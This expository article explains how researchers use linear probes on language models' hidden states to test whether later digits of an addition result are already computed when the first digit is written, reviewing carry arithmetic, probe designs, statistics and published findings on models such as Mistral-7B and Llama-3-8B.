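# Linear probing of later result digits in language models that write numbers from left to right

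## Why would a model need later digits before it writes them?

Linear probing of later result digits tests how much of an answer a language model has already worked out when it starts to write that answer. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Given the prompt "147 + 255 =", it writes 4, then 0, then 2. Children learn to add from the units leftward, because each column can pass a carry to the column on its left. In this sum, the leading digit is 4 rather than 3 only because 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, which then carry 1 into the hundreds. The model has to write the 4 before it writes either of the digits that follow. Researchers record the model's internal activity at that point and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the 0 or the 2 from it.

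Addition is useful to study because researchers know every intermediate result in advance and can check, column by column, a claim about what a network computes. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gives this as one reason for studying carries.

### From prompt to first digit

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or short groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts one token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions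 to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then reworks the vector at each position. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

The information that determines the answer's first digit must be in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, usually at the equals sign, by the last layer. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums, then overwrote its internal activity at every position before the equals sign. They found that the addition did not depend on that activity. The model did all its adding from the equals sign onward, one answer digit at a time.

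How much of the result a model must have computed by the equals sign depends on its vocabulary. Under single-digit tokenization, each digit is its own token, so writing 402 takes three runs through the network. Under multi-digit tokenization, every number of up to three digits has its own token, so 402 takes only one run. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen as single-digit, and newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models as multi-digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that these are two different tasks, because a multi-digit model has to solve all of 147 + 255 in a single run, whereas a single-digit model can leave the 0 and the 2 for later runs. Single-digit models are therefore the interesting case for probing, since a multi-digit model's hidden state has to contain all three digits anyway.

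The problem also arises for models with multi-digit tokens when a number is too long for one token. In an example from *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), Llama 3 splits 231234 + 124514 into three-digit pieces and writes the answer as 355 and then 748. The correct first piece depends on whether the hundreds column carries into the thousands. *IGC* (2025) documents that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the place value of a digit inside a token varies with the length of the whole number. One advantage of three-digit operands is that they avoid this variation.

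A linear probe is a very simple classifier applied to a hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the highest score is its prediction. Researchers fit the weights on many sums for which they know the right label, such as the units digit of the answer, and leave the language model itself unchanged. If the probe then predicts the label on sums outside its training set clearly better than chance (about 10% for a digit whose ten values are equally common), the digit is decodable from that hidden state. This does not mean that the model uses the digit. Alain and Bengio proposed the technique before large language models existed, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), to study what the individual layers of a network contribute.

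### Column addition, written down

The notation below follows Baeumel and colleagues. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, so that column i is the 10^i place. The column sum t_i is the sum of the operands' digits in column i before any carry. The carry c_i is the amount that comes into column i from the column to its right, and s_i is the digit of the result in column i. Then:

- T_i = t_i + c_i, the column's total including the carry
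- s_i = T_i mod 10, the last digit of that total
- c_(i+1) = floor(T_i / 10), what is left over for the next column
- c_0 = 0, since nothing lies to the right of the units

A model that produces one digit at a time writes a three-digit sum in the order s_2, s_1, s_0. Column addition works in the opposite order, starting from s_0, because each later step needs the carry from the step before.

Here are two sums that look almost alike from the left.

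| | 147 + 293 | 147 + 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Units: t_0, then s_0 and c_1 | 10, then 0 and 1 | 12, then 2 and 1 |
| Tens: t_1 | 13 | 9 |
| Tens with carry: T_1, then s_1 and c_2 | 14, then 4 and 1 | 10, then 0 and 1 |
| Hundreds: t_2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hundreds with carry: T_2, then s_2 | 4, then 4 | 4, then 4 |
| Result | 440 | 402 |

In both 147 + 293 and 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add to 3 and receive a carry, so the results begin with 4. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13, which produces a carry whatever the units digits are. Even without the units, 140 + 290 is 430. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, one short of a carry, so they carry into the hundreds only because they receive a carry from the units. With 252 in place of 255, the units produce no carry and the answer is 399. A carry that reaches a column only by passing through another one in between, like the one in 147 + 255,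 is a cascading carry.

### How far a correct writer has to look

Suppose the digits of two operands are random. There are 100 equally likely pairs of digits in any column, and they fall into groups of very convenient sizes:

- 45 pairs sum to 8 or less. The column sends no carry to the left, because even an incoming 1 brings it to 9 at most.
- 45 pairs sum to 10 or more. The column sends a carry whatever comes in.
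- 10 pairs sum to exactly 9. The column sends a carry if it receives one, and otherwise does not.

Someone writing from the left can determine the incoming carry from the next column alone 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the digits in that column sum to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one, and the writer has to look at a second column. That column also has a 10% chance of summing to 9, so the writer needs a third column in 1% of cases, a fourth in 0.1%, and so on, for an average of about 1.11 columns. The search ends at the units column at the latest, because no carry enters it and a sum of 9 there produces none.

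In the sum of two three-digit numbers, the hundreds digit depends partly on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits alone determine this in 90% of sums. In the other 10%, they add up to 9, so the tens column carries only if the units do. That 10% consists of 4.5% where the units carry, as in 147 + 255 = 402, and 5.5% where they don't, as in 256 + 142 = 398.

For random operands, the next column is enough to determine the carry 90% of the time, because only 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, the one sum that leaves the carry undecided. Baeumel and colleagues count possible sums instead of pairs. Eighteen of the nineteen sums from 0 to 18 determine the carry, which would make the next column sufficient about 95% of the time. But this count gives a sum of 0, which only one pair produces, the same weight as a sum of 9, which ten pairs produce.

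These proportions determine how much accuracy a model gains by looking at more columns. A model that ignored carries would get the leading digit of a three-digit sum wrong 49.5% of the time. Looking at one column, and guessing at random when its digits sum to 9, cuts that to 5%. Looking at the second column removes the remaining 5%, and for longer numbers each further column removes a tenth as much error as the one before. A model that learned only the one-digit lookahead heuristic, which Baeumel and colleagues attribute to the models they tested, would get most of the available accuracy by looking at just one column.

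Long cascades are also rare in training data. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the deepest class of cascades occurs in about three of every ten thousand random ten-digit sums. Consistent with this, the earlier one-layer model of Quirke and Barez did well on sums like 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column, but badly on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two.

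### The carry is not the digit

Needing to use the tens column is different from needing to compute the tens digit of the answer, though the two are easy to confuse. The difference affects what a probe result can mean.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry into the hundreds is certain, and so is the leading 4. The tens digit of the answer still depends on the units. It is 3 if they produce no carry and 4 if they do. A model could therefore always write the first digit correctly in sums like this without having determined the second. Knowing the answer's tens digit is also not enough to determine the carry into the hundreds, since a 4 can come from a tens total of 4, which carries nothing, or 14, which carries 1.

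The carry can also be treated as a question about size. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential", which adds up the column sums to the right of the current position after dividing each by 10 once for every place of distance. Rounding the potential down gives the carry. At the hundreds, the potential is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40 for 147 + 293 and 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02 for 147 + 255, so the carry is 1 in both cases. Equivalently, there is a carry into the hundreds when the numbers formed by the operands' last two digits add up to at least 100, as in 47 + 93 = 140 and 47 + 55 = 102. A rough estimate of that sum is enough for 147 + 293, without working through the tens and units digit by digit. For 147 + 255, an estimate that was 3 too low would miss the carry and make the first digit 3 instead of 4.

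The next digit reveals the carry in one case, when the next column sums to 9. The tens digit of the answer is then either 9, if no carry came in and none goes out, or 0, if a carry came in and passes through. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses this for masked diffusion models, language models that can fill in the positions of an answer in any order. It counts a position's carry as available if the column to its right "kills" a carry (sum of 8 or less) or "generates" one (10 or more), or if that column's correct answer digit is already visible. So in the 10% of cases where one column sum is not enough, the column sum and the next result digit together would be enough. But a model about to write s_2 has not written s_1 yet. It would have to work out s_1 internally, and for that it needs the carry from the units, which already determines the carry into s_2.

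A model needs carries to write a correct sum from left to right, but it doesn't need the later digits themselves. It might still compute those digits along the way, since getting a digit from the column sum and incoming carry takes little extra computation. Because a model can represent the carries without the digits, Dalton trains separate probes for the incoming carry, the outgoing carry and the output digit of each column.

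### Could a model work out every column first?

In principle, a model can work out later digits before it writes them, because all the operand digits are in the prompt and attention can reach any of them by the time the model arrives at the equals sign. But it has to compute the chain of carries within its layers.

Quirke and colleagues describe an exact way to do this from left to right. Each column gets one of three values: 0 if it certainly sends no carry, 1 if it certainly does, and U, for uncertain, if it sums to 9. When a column is combined with the one on its right, the result is the left value if that is 0 or 1, and the right value if the left is U. For 147 + 255, the tens are U and the units are 1, so the carry into the hundreds is 1. For 555 + 448, the values are U, U and 1, which combine to 1, the first digit of the answer, 1003. The units column is never U, so the final value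 is always 0 or 1. Because the grouping doesn't affect the result, a network can combine neighbouring columns in parallel and finish eight columns in three rounds instead of seven.

Small transformers can learn something like this. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 of them, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Rare cases such as long cascades made up 60% of the training data, and 29 of the models got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar split between layers in two-layer models: the first mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines which positions need a carry and then adds it. He found the same split in small models that write from left to right, and suggestive evidence of it in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

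I would not lean on these results too hard as a guide to what large models do.

Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings transfer, and they note that large production models appear to add by a mixture of methods. Their small models also saw far more cascades in training than ordinary text would supply. Even these near-perfect adders do not resolve every carry early. The three-valued procedure removes all uncertainty by the equals sign, but in the trained networks the resolved carry appears only around the position where the model needs it for an answer digit.

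A model could therefore produce correct output in several ways. When a single-digit model writes the 4 of 402, it might already encode the 0 and the 2. It might instead encode the carry but neither digit, or its output might be a guess based on a 9 in the tens column. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the model's internal state. Baeumel and colleagues ask which of the digits s_1 and s_0 a probe can read from the hidden state when the model is about to write s_2.

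## How is a probe for a later digit built and scored?

Building a probe for a later digit takes a few thousand sums, one run of the language model on each, and a small classifier for every combination of digit and layer. Baeumel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They generate 5,000 different sums of two operands between 100 and 899, with results between 200 and 999, so that every answer has three digits. Each sum becomes a bare prompt such as "147 + 255 =", with no worked example before it.
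2. They run the language model, with its weights frozen, on each prompt.
3. They save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after every layer. For Mistral-7B, that means 32 vectors per sum, each with 4,096 numbers.
4. They label the vectors with the digits of the result. For 147 + 255, the labels are s_2 = 4, s_1 = 0 and s_0 = 2.
5. They train a separate linear probe for each digit at each layer, using 4,500 of the sums. Three digits and 32 layers make 96 probes.
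6. They score every probe on the other 500 sums. The score is the share of sums for which the probe predicts the right digit.

Baeumel and colleagues first did this with Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the later version of the paper, they replaced Gemma-7B with two sizes of its successor, Gemma 2.

The last token of the prompt is the equals sign, or a space after it if the tokenizer gives that space its own token. Once the model has written the 4 of 402, the 4 becomes the last token, and the model computes the 0 from the hidden state there. The reading position moves one token to the right with every digit:

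| Last token so far | Digit the model writes next | How early a probe for s_0 would be |
|---|---|---|
| = | s_2 = 4 | two digits early |
| 4 | s_1 = 0 | one digit early |
| 0 | s_0 = 2 | not early at all |

Baeumel and colleagues read all three digits at the end of the prompt. A researcher who also wanted to read them at other positions would train new probes there, because the hidden state at an equals sign differs from the hidden state at a digit in many ways unrelated to the answer. One run on the text "147 + 255 = 402" would supply the hidden states at all three positions, because each token in these models can draw only on tokens to its left, so the digits after the equals sign cannot affect the hidden state there. This shortcut is safe only if the model would have written 402 itself. If it would have started with a 3, the supplied 4 gives it a partial answer it would not have produced.

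### Four forms of probe

Here, h is the hidden state and d is the number of entries in it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) describes four ways to predict a digit from h. The weight counts below are for d = 4,096.

| Probe | Predicted digit | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | the k from 0 to 9 with the highest score w_k · h + b_k | 40,970 |
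| Scalar regression | w · h + b, rounded to the nearest whole number | 4,097 |
| Circular probe | (10 / 2π) × atan2(w_1 · h, w_2 · h), rounded, with 10 counting as 0 | 8,192 |
| Small nonlinear network | the k with the highest entry in W_2 ReLU(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 | about 2.1 million |

The softmax classifier has one weight vector per digit. During training, it turns its ten scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is the score for digit k. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make −log p_y as small as possible on average, where y is the right digit. Statisticians know this method as multi-class logistic regression. (Sun and colleagues leave out the constants b_k.)

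Scalar regression treats the digit as a quantity. Training fits a single weight vector w and a bias b to minimise the squared difference between w · h + b and the digit, usually with a penalty on large weights.

A circular probe projects the hidden state h onto a plane and uses the function atan2 to compute the angle of the resulting point from its two coordinates. Each digit corresponds to a tenth of a full turn. The nonlinear network has an intermediate layer of 512 units between h and the ten scores. This layer uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the boundaries between digits can be curved.

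Researchers use the name "linear probe" for both the softmax classifier and scalar regression, although the two can give opposite results on the same hidden states. Suppose a model stores a digit only as one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle. The softmax classifier and the circular probe can identify all ten digits. Scalar regression projects the circle onto a line, where different digits can land on the same point. Even with no noise in the hidden states, the best least-squares fit predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and about 1.9 for both 1 and 3. Rounding gives the wrong answer for eight of the ten digits, and the predictions for the other two, 4 and 5, fall exactly on a rounding boundary.

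The softmax classifier can reproduce both of the simpler probes. With w_k = k·w and b_k = k·b − k²/2, it gives its highest score to the whole number nearest to w · h + b, which is what scalar regression predicts. With w_k = cos(2πk/10)·u + sin(2πk/10)·v, for two vectors u and v, it gives its highest score to the digit whose point on the circle is closest in angle. A softmax classifier can therefore in principle decode any digit that either simpler probe can, but it has more weights to fit. Sun and colleagues found that scalar regression failed on hidden states where the other three forms worked, so a report that "a linear probe failed" is hard to interpret unless it names the kind of probe.

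### Why probe one digit at a time?

Training a separate classifier for each digit gives more examples per class than training one to predict the whole result. With 4,500 training sums, each units digit has about 450 examples, while each of the 800 possible results from 200 to 999 has fewer than six on average. Scoring each digit separately also shows which digits a hidden state encodes. If only the whole result were scored, a hidden state that encoded the 4 of 402 but neither later digit would count as a complete failure.

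Another option is to predict the size of the number with scalar regression. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) did this with two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. They asked the models to add two numbers of 2 to 10 digits and fitted regressions at each layer. Each regression predicted the base-2 logarithm of either one of the operands, from the activations at its last digit, or the model's own answer, from the activations at the end of the prompt. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the right number.

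For a result of 402, a 1% margin runs from 398 to 406. A prediction inside this margin can have the wrong first digit and almost any last digit. The high correlation is also less impressive because the numbers vary so much in length. If the numbers of each length are uniformly random, a predictor that uses only the count of digits explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-2-7B. Predictions from the first layer formed one horizontal band for each length, and they became finer only in the middle layers. A nonlinear network with 256 intermediate units gave no clear improvement.

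When Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers, the model wrote a larger answer in up to 73% of trials. This shows that the decoded direction has some influence on the answer's size, but not whether it affects individual digits.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a probe for each digit because models' mistakes made it plausible that the model handles digits separately. In Llama 3 8B's sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and models are more likely to write 633 or 823, which have one wrong digit, than closer numbers such as 831 or 834, which a noisy estimate of the sum should produce.

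Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B single numbers up to 2,000 and saved the hidden state h at the last token of each number. They fitted circular probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. Each probe is a matrix P with two rows, fitted to bring P h as close as possible to (cos(2πx_i/10), sin(2πx_i/10)), the point on the circle for the digit x_i. Sun and colleagues fit the angle instead. Fitting the point has an advantage where the digits wrap from 9 back to 0. If the true digit is 0, a prediction of 9.9 is nearly perfect as a point, but counts as an error of almost ten if training compares the numbers directly.

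Levy and Geva repeated the experiment in other bases. In base 7, for example, 402 is 1113, so the probes predict those digits instead. Averaged over all layers from the third onward, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Accuracy in most other bases did not exceed 20%, although it was higher in base 5. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The contrast between bases is good evidence for a digit-wise code, because probes that extracted only the number's size would not be expected to do better in base 10.

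The researchers also edited the hidden states of Llama 3 8B while it computed sums like 375 + 0. For example, moving the tens digit of 375 halfway around its circle should change the number to 325. The output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and about half of the outputs were close to the target. The circles therefore affect the model's output, but the low success rate suggests that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

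Levy and Geva's result justifies probing in base 10, one digit at a time, but all of their probes read numbers that were already in the prompt. The later digits of a sum are not in the text yet, so the model would have to compute them before any probe could find them.

### When is a digit linearly separable?

A model can contain a digit in a form that no linear classifier can use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in number embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They trained softmax classifiers to predict a number's remainder after division by T, which is the last digit when T = 10. They scored them with Cohen's kappa, κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), which is 0% at chance and 100% for perfect prediction for any T.

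The embeddings of every model examined contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, but such patterns do not show that a model represents the last digit. A probe for the last digit reached κ = 85% on a transformer with about 300 million parameters, but stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text strictly in sequence, trained on the same text. The LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the ten groups overlapped.

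Fu and colleagues prove that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to beat chance. Their counterexample places each number n on a line at A·(n mod T) + B·floor(n/T). With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, this position is n itself. The last digits cycle from 0 to 9 along the line 100 times between 0 and 999, but a linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals. Its accuracy on the last digit is therefore at most 1/10 + 9/1000, or 10.9%.

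The hundreds digit does not have this problem, because its ten values correspond to ten intervals, 0 to 99, 100 to 199 and so on. If a hidden state stored only the exact size of the result, a linear probe could decode s_2 perfectly but s_0 hardly at all. Low accuracy on s_0 alone could therefore mean either that the state stores the result in this form or that the model has not computed the units digit.

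In experiments by Fu and colleagues, separability depended on the training text, the architecture and the optimizer (the rule for updating weights). Replacing the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from elsewhere lowered κ for the last digit from 85% to 29%. Drawing every number independently at random lowered it to chance, although the repeating patterns survived. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 39%. Tokenization also mattered in models trained only on addition, where probes were almost perfect when numbers spanned several tokens and near chance when every number was one token.

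Results for ordinary pretrained models are more reassuring. Fu and colleagues tested eight, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and κ for the last digit was at least 99% in each. For numbers of up to six digits that span several tokens, they probed a middle layer's hidden state at the number's final token, and κ was at least 98% in all seven models tested this way. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 stayed near chance except on DeepSeek-V3's embeddings, so the probes were not simply learning any label they were given. A softmax classifier is therefore a sensible first choice for result digits in such models, though a model might store a result it is still computing in a different form from a number it has read.

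### The correct digit or the model's digit?

A hidden state can reasonably be labeled with either the correct digit of the sum or the digit that the model goes on to write. These labels differ exactly when the model gets a digit wrong. If it answers 147 + 255 with 392, the labels for s_2, s_1 and s_0 are 4, 0 and 2 based on the correct sum, and 3, 9 and 2 based on the model's answer.

A probe for the correct digit tests whether the hidden state contains information about the right answer, even if the model doesn't use it. A probe for the model's digit tests whether the hidden state already predicts what the model will write, right or wrong. The model's digit is the more direct label for claims about planning, since a plan can be mistaken. But it is messier to collect, because the model writes its later digits after the hidden state in question, and they can depend on the digits written in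 between. If the researcher samples at random from the likely tokens, the same hidden state can also lead to different labels. Baeumel and colleagues use a low temperature, which makes the model output its most likely token nearly every time.

On ordinary two-operand sums, the choice of label has little effect on the score. Mistral-7B gets 93.4% of Baeumel and colleagues' sums entirely right and Gemma-7B gets 96.5%, so the two labels for any digit differ on at most 6.6% and 3.5% of the sums. The choice has a much larger effect when the model gets many of the test sums wrong. Sun and colleagues, who train probes for both labels on the first digit, build a dataset in which the model gets that digit wrong half of the time.

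The first digit also provides a check on the procedure. A single-digit model's output layer scores the possible next tokens, and these scores are linear in the last hidden state, apart from a rescaling that does not affect their ranking. The model therefore already contains a linear classifier that always predicts its next digit from the last layer. A new classifier trained from examples can still be less accurate. Sun and colleagues' probes for the model's first digit levelled off at about 92% accuracy in the final layers, after training on only 560 sums. Most of the remaining errors probably occurred because training did not find the right weights, not because the hidden state lacked the information. For s_1 and s_0, such a classifier is not guaranteed to exist at the equals sign, because the output layer there scores only the next token.

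### How much can 500 test sums establish?

The leading digit, s_2, needs a higher baseline than the usual chance level of 0.10, which is nearly right for s_0. If both operands are at least 100 and their sum is below 1,000, there are 800 ordered pairs that add to 999 and one that adds to 200. If all allowed pairs are equally likely, 23% of the results begin with 9 and fewer than 2% begin with 2. A probe that always predicted 9 would score 0.23 on s_2, 0.11 on s_1 and 0.10 on s_0.

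The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test sums is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.10 and n = 500, it is 0.013. Guessing would score between about 0.07 and 0.13 in 95% of such tests, so an accuracy of 0.20 at a layer chosen in advance is very unlikely to come from guessing. The standard error grows to 0.022 for an accuracy of 0.50, so gaps of two or three percentage points between probes are too small to interpret. The formula covers only variation from the choice of test sums. A different set of training sums would also produce a slightly different probe, so Fu and colleagues average 30 runs with different random seeds and splits.

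A softmax classifier on a 4,096-wide hidden state has about 41,000 weights, roughly nine for every training sum. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate up to about 8,000 points into two arbitrary groups, provided that the points do not lie mostly along a few directions. The probe could thus fit 4,500 random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training sums is worthless as evidence. Memorizing labels does not help on unseen sums and tends to lower the test score. But the probe might also learn some of the arithmetic from the operands, and researchers test for this with control tasks, which use arbitrary labels.

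Reporting only the best layer's accuracy inflates the result. If 32 layers contained no information about a digit, the accuracy of each layer's probe would vary around 0.10, with a standard error of 0.013. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.128 and exceed 0.14 in about one experiment out of twenty. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers are tested on the same sums and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. Even so, a best-layer accuracy of 0.13 is no evidence that a digit is decodable, while one of 0.20 is. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on a separate validation set, for which Zhu and colleagues reserve a tenth of their data, or by plotting the accuracy of every layer, as Baeumel and colleagues do.

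## Which later digits can be read while the first digit is being written?

Baeumel and colleagues found that probes at the equals sign read the first result digit well in every model they tested. How well probes read the later digits depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. In Mistral-7B and the Gemma models, which write one digit per token, the second digit is harder to read than the first, and the third is barely readable. Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and probes read all three digits well.

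| Model | Tokens for 402 | Probe accuracy on s_2 | on s_1 | on s_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Gemma | 4, 0, 2 | high | notably higher than on s_0 | below 0.24 at every layer |
| Llama-3-8B | 402 | high | high | high |

The only figure stated for these curves is the bound of 0.24. Baeumel and colleagues give it in both the first version of their paper, from February 2025, and the later one, where the Gemma 2 results are for the 9B model. The bound therefore covers three single-digit models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

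Baeumel and colleagues published the work in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Suzhou on interpreting neural networks that process language.

### How low is 0.24?

Weak arithmetic does not explain the low score on s_0. Mistral-7B writes the correct s_2 in 94.0% of these sums and Gemma 2 9B in 98.8%. Mistral gets more than 90% of the sums entirely right, so it usually writes the correct units digit, but two tokens after the probed position.

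A score just under 0.24 would also be well above the 0.10 that guessing gives. It would be roughly what a probe achieves if the hidden state narrows the ten possible digits down to four or five. Very little information is enough for that:

- If the hidden state contained only whether s_0 is odd or even, the best possible score would be 0.20.
- If it contained only whether the units column carries, the best possible score would be 0.19. Without a carry, the most common units digit is 9, which comes from 10 of the 100 digit pairs. With a carry, it is 0, which comes from another 9.

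The bound therefore means that a linear probe cannot reliably read the digit itself. It leaves room for partial information about the units column.

An accuracy near 0.55 on s_1 would fit a model that has added only the tens. Suppose the hidden state contains the tens column sum, such as the 9 in 147 + 255, but nothing about the units. The tens digit of the answer is then either the last digit of that sum or the digit after it, here 9 or 0, depending on whether the units produce a carry. The better guess is no carry, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits do not produce one. An accuracy far above 0.55 would mean that the hidden state also contains information about the carry from the units. The description "notably higher than on s_0" is compatible with either accuracy.

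Baeumel and colleagues favour the first reading. They take the low score on s_0 as evidence that these models do not use the units while writing s_2, and the higher score on s_1 as a sign of a one-digit lookahead (H1). They then test H1 against the models' errors.

*Modular Arithmetic*, from the same research group, found the same ordering without using probes. It used a statistical score to search Gemma 2 9B for neurons specific to one digit position. It identified a clear group for the hundreds and a weaker one for the tens in intermediate layers, but no dedicated group for the units.

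### Why are all three digits readable in Llama?

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the Llama result to the model's vocabulary, which makes it choose all three digits in one step. Its output layer has to rank the token 402 above 401 and 407, so the last hidden state must differ between sums whose results differ only in the units digit. Mistral's output layer only has to rank 4 above the other digits, whether the answer is 402 or 407.

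This argument explains why the information is present, but not quite why a linear probe can find it. In principle, the hidden state could store only the size of the result. An output layer could still pick the right token, just as a softmax classifier can reproduce scalar regression, but a linear probe for the units digit would fail, as in Fu and colleagues' counterexample. The high accuracy on s_0 therefore shows that Llama stores the result in a form that is easier for a linear probe to read than its vocabulary requires. This is not very surprising, since Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B uses a digit-by-digit code for the numbers it reads.

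The Llama result is also a check on the method, because it shows that 4,500 sums and a linear classifier are enough to find a units digit when a model of about this size has one in readable form. The comparison between Llama and Mistral is weaker as evidence about tokenization, because the models also differ in training data and many other respects.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, using small four-layer transformers trained on arithmetic. Versions of the models differ in whether the operands, and separately the result, are whole-number tokens or strings of digits. For each version, linear probes were used to test whether the hundreds, tens and units digits of the result could be read after every layer, in the five best models from different random starts. When the result was a single token, all three digits were readable at the same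 time. When the models wrote it digit by digit, only the first digit they wrote was readable, and probe accuracy for the other two mostly stayed near chance. Moderately more flexible probes, with a hidden layer of 64 units, gave broadly the same results.

This is good evidence that output tokenization alone can produce the contrast between Llama and Mistral. It is weaker evidence about lookahead, because these models write the units digit first. No carry enters the units column, so the first digit doesn't depend on the tens or hundreds, and working out those digits early would not help the models write it. When a model writes the hundreds first, that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. As an exception to the pattern, the tens and hundreds were readable above chance at two earlier layers in the models that read whole-number tokens but wrote separate digits.

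*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found, using 12,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 999, that changes to training can also affect how readable the units digit is. Its probes predict last digits as points on a circle, much as Levy and Geva's do. After ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, the last digits of both operands were readable at the position where the answer begins. The last digit of their sum became much more readable when the training included an additional numerical objective. The two digits that determine s_0 can thus be more readable in a hidden state than s_0 itself.

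### Where in the network do the digits appear?

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) probed the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to follow instructions, for the result. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 147+255 = ", and the probes were softmax classifiers on the hidden state at the last token. Yan trained them on 80% of each dataset, tested them on the rest and averaged five runs. Layer 0 is the input to the first of the 32 layers.

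| What the probe predicts | Classes | Training examples per class | Near its ceiling from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one column produces a carry | 2 | 400 | about layer 19 |
| The exact sum within a range such as 500 to 509 | 10 | 320 | about layer 19 |
| One digit of any three-digit sum | 10 | about 80 | about layer 28 |

The carry probes' accuracy starts near 0.50, which is chance for a yes-or-no question with balanced answers. It rises steadily from about layer 14 and is close to perfect by layer 19 for the units, tens and hundreds columns. Accuracy on the carry out of the hundreds peaks around layers 19 and 20, then drops noticeably before recovering slightly. Yan suggests that later layers partly overwrite or transform the carry once it is less useful. A researcher who probed only the last layer could therefore underestimate what earlier layers represented.

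The digit probes improve from the middle layers onward and level off after about layer 28. This agrees with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that all three digits are readable in Llama, with a different prompt and the fine-tuned version of the model. The curves for the hundreds, tens and units have similar shapes. If Llama worked through the columns one at a time from the right, and each layer made its new digit readable immediately, the units digit should become readable first. Yan's curves show no such sequence, but probes that only detect the digits late could miss a staggered computation.

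Yan compared the probes with the "logit lens", which applies the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which token the model would write if it stopped there. Across 1,000 sums, the correct token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29. Yan describes this token as the first digit of the sum, but in Llama 3 it is the whole sum, as Yan's diagram of 66 + 75 shows with a single token for 141. The logit lens therefore tests for all three digits at once, and its late result is consistent with that of the digit probes.

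Yan also took a hundreds-digit probe trained on addition and tested it on other operations. Its accuracy peaked at about 0.9 on subtraction and 0.8 on multiplication, so Llama seems to represent the leading digit of a result in a similar way whichever operation produced it. We should expect some transfer in the late layers, because 147 + 255, 603 − 201 and 6 × 67 all have to lead to the same output token, 402.

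The exact numbers are less certain than the broad pattern. In an earlier version, Yan reported the transfer results the other way around, with peaks above 0.8 on multiplication and at 0.6 to 0.7 on subtraction. The logit lens peak also changed, from 45% of the sums at layer 30 to 22% at layer 29. The carry and digit probes level off at the same layers in both versions.

### Layer 19 or layer 28?

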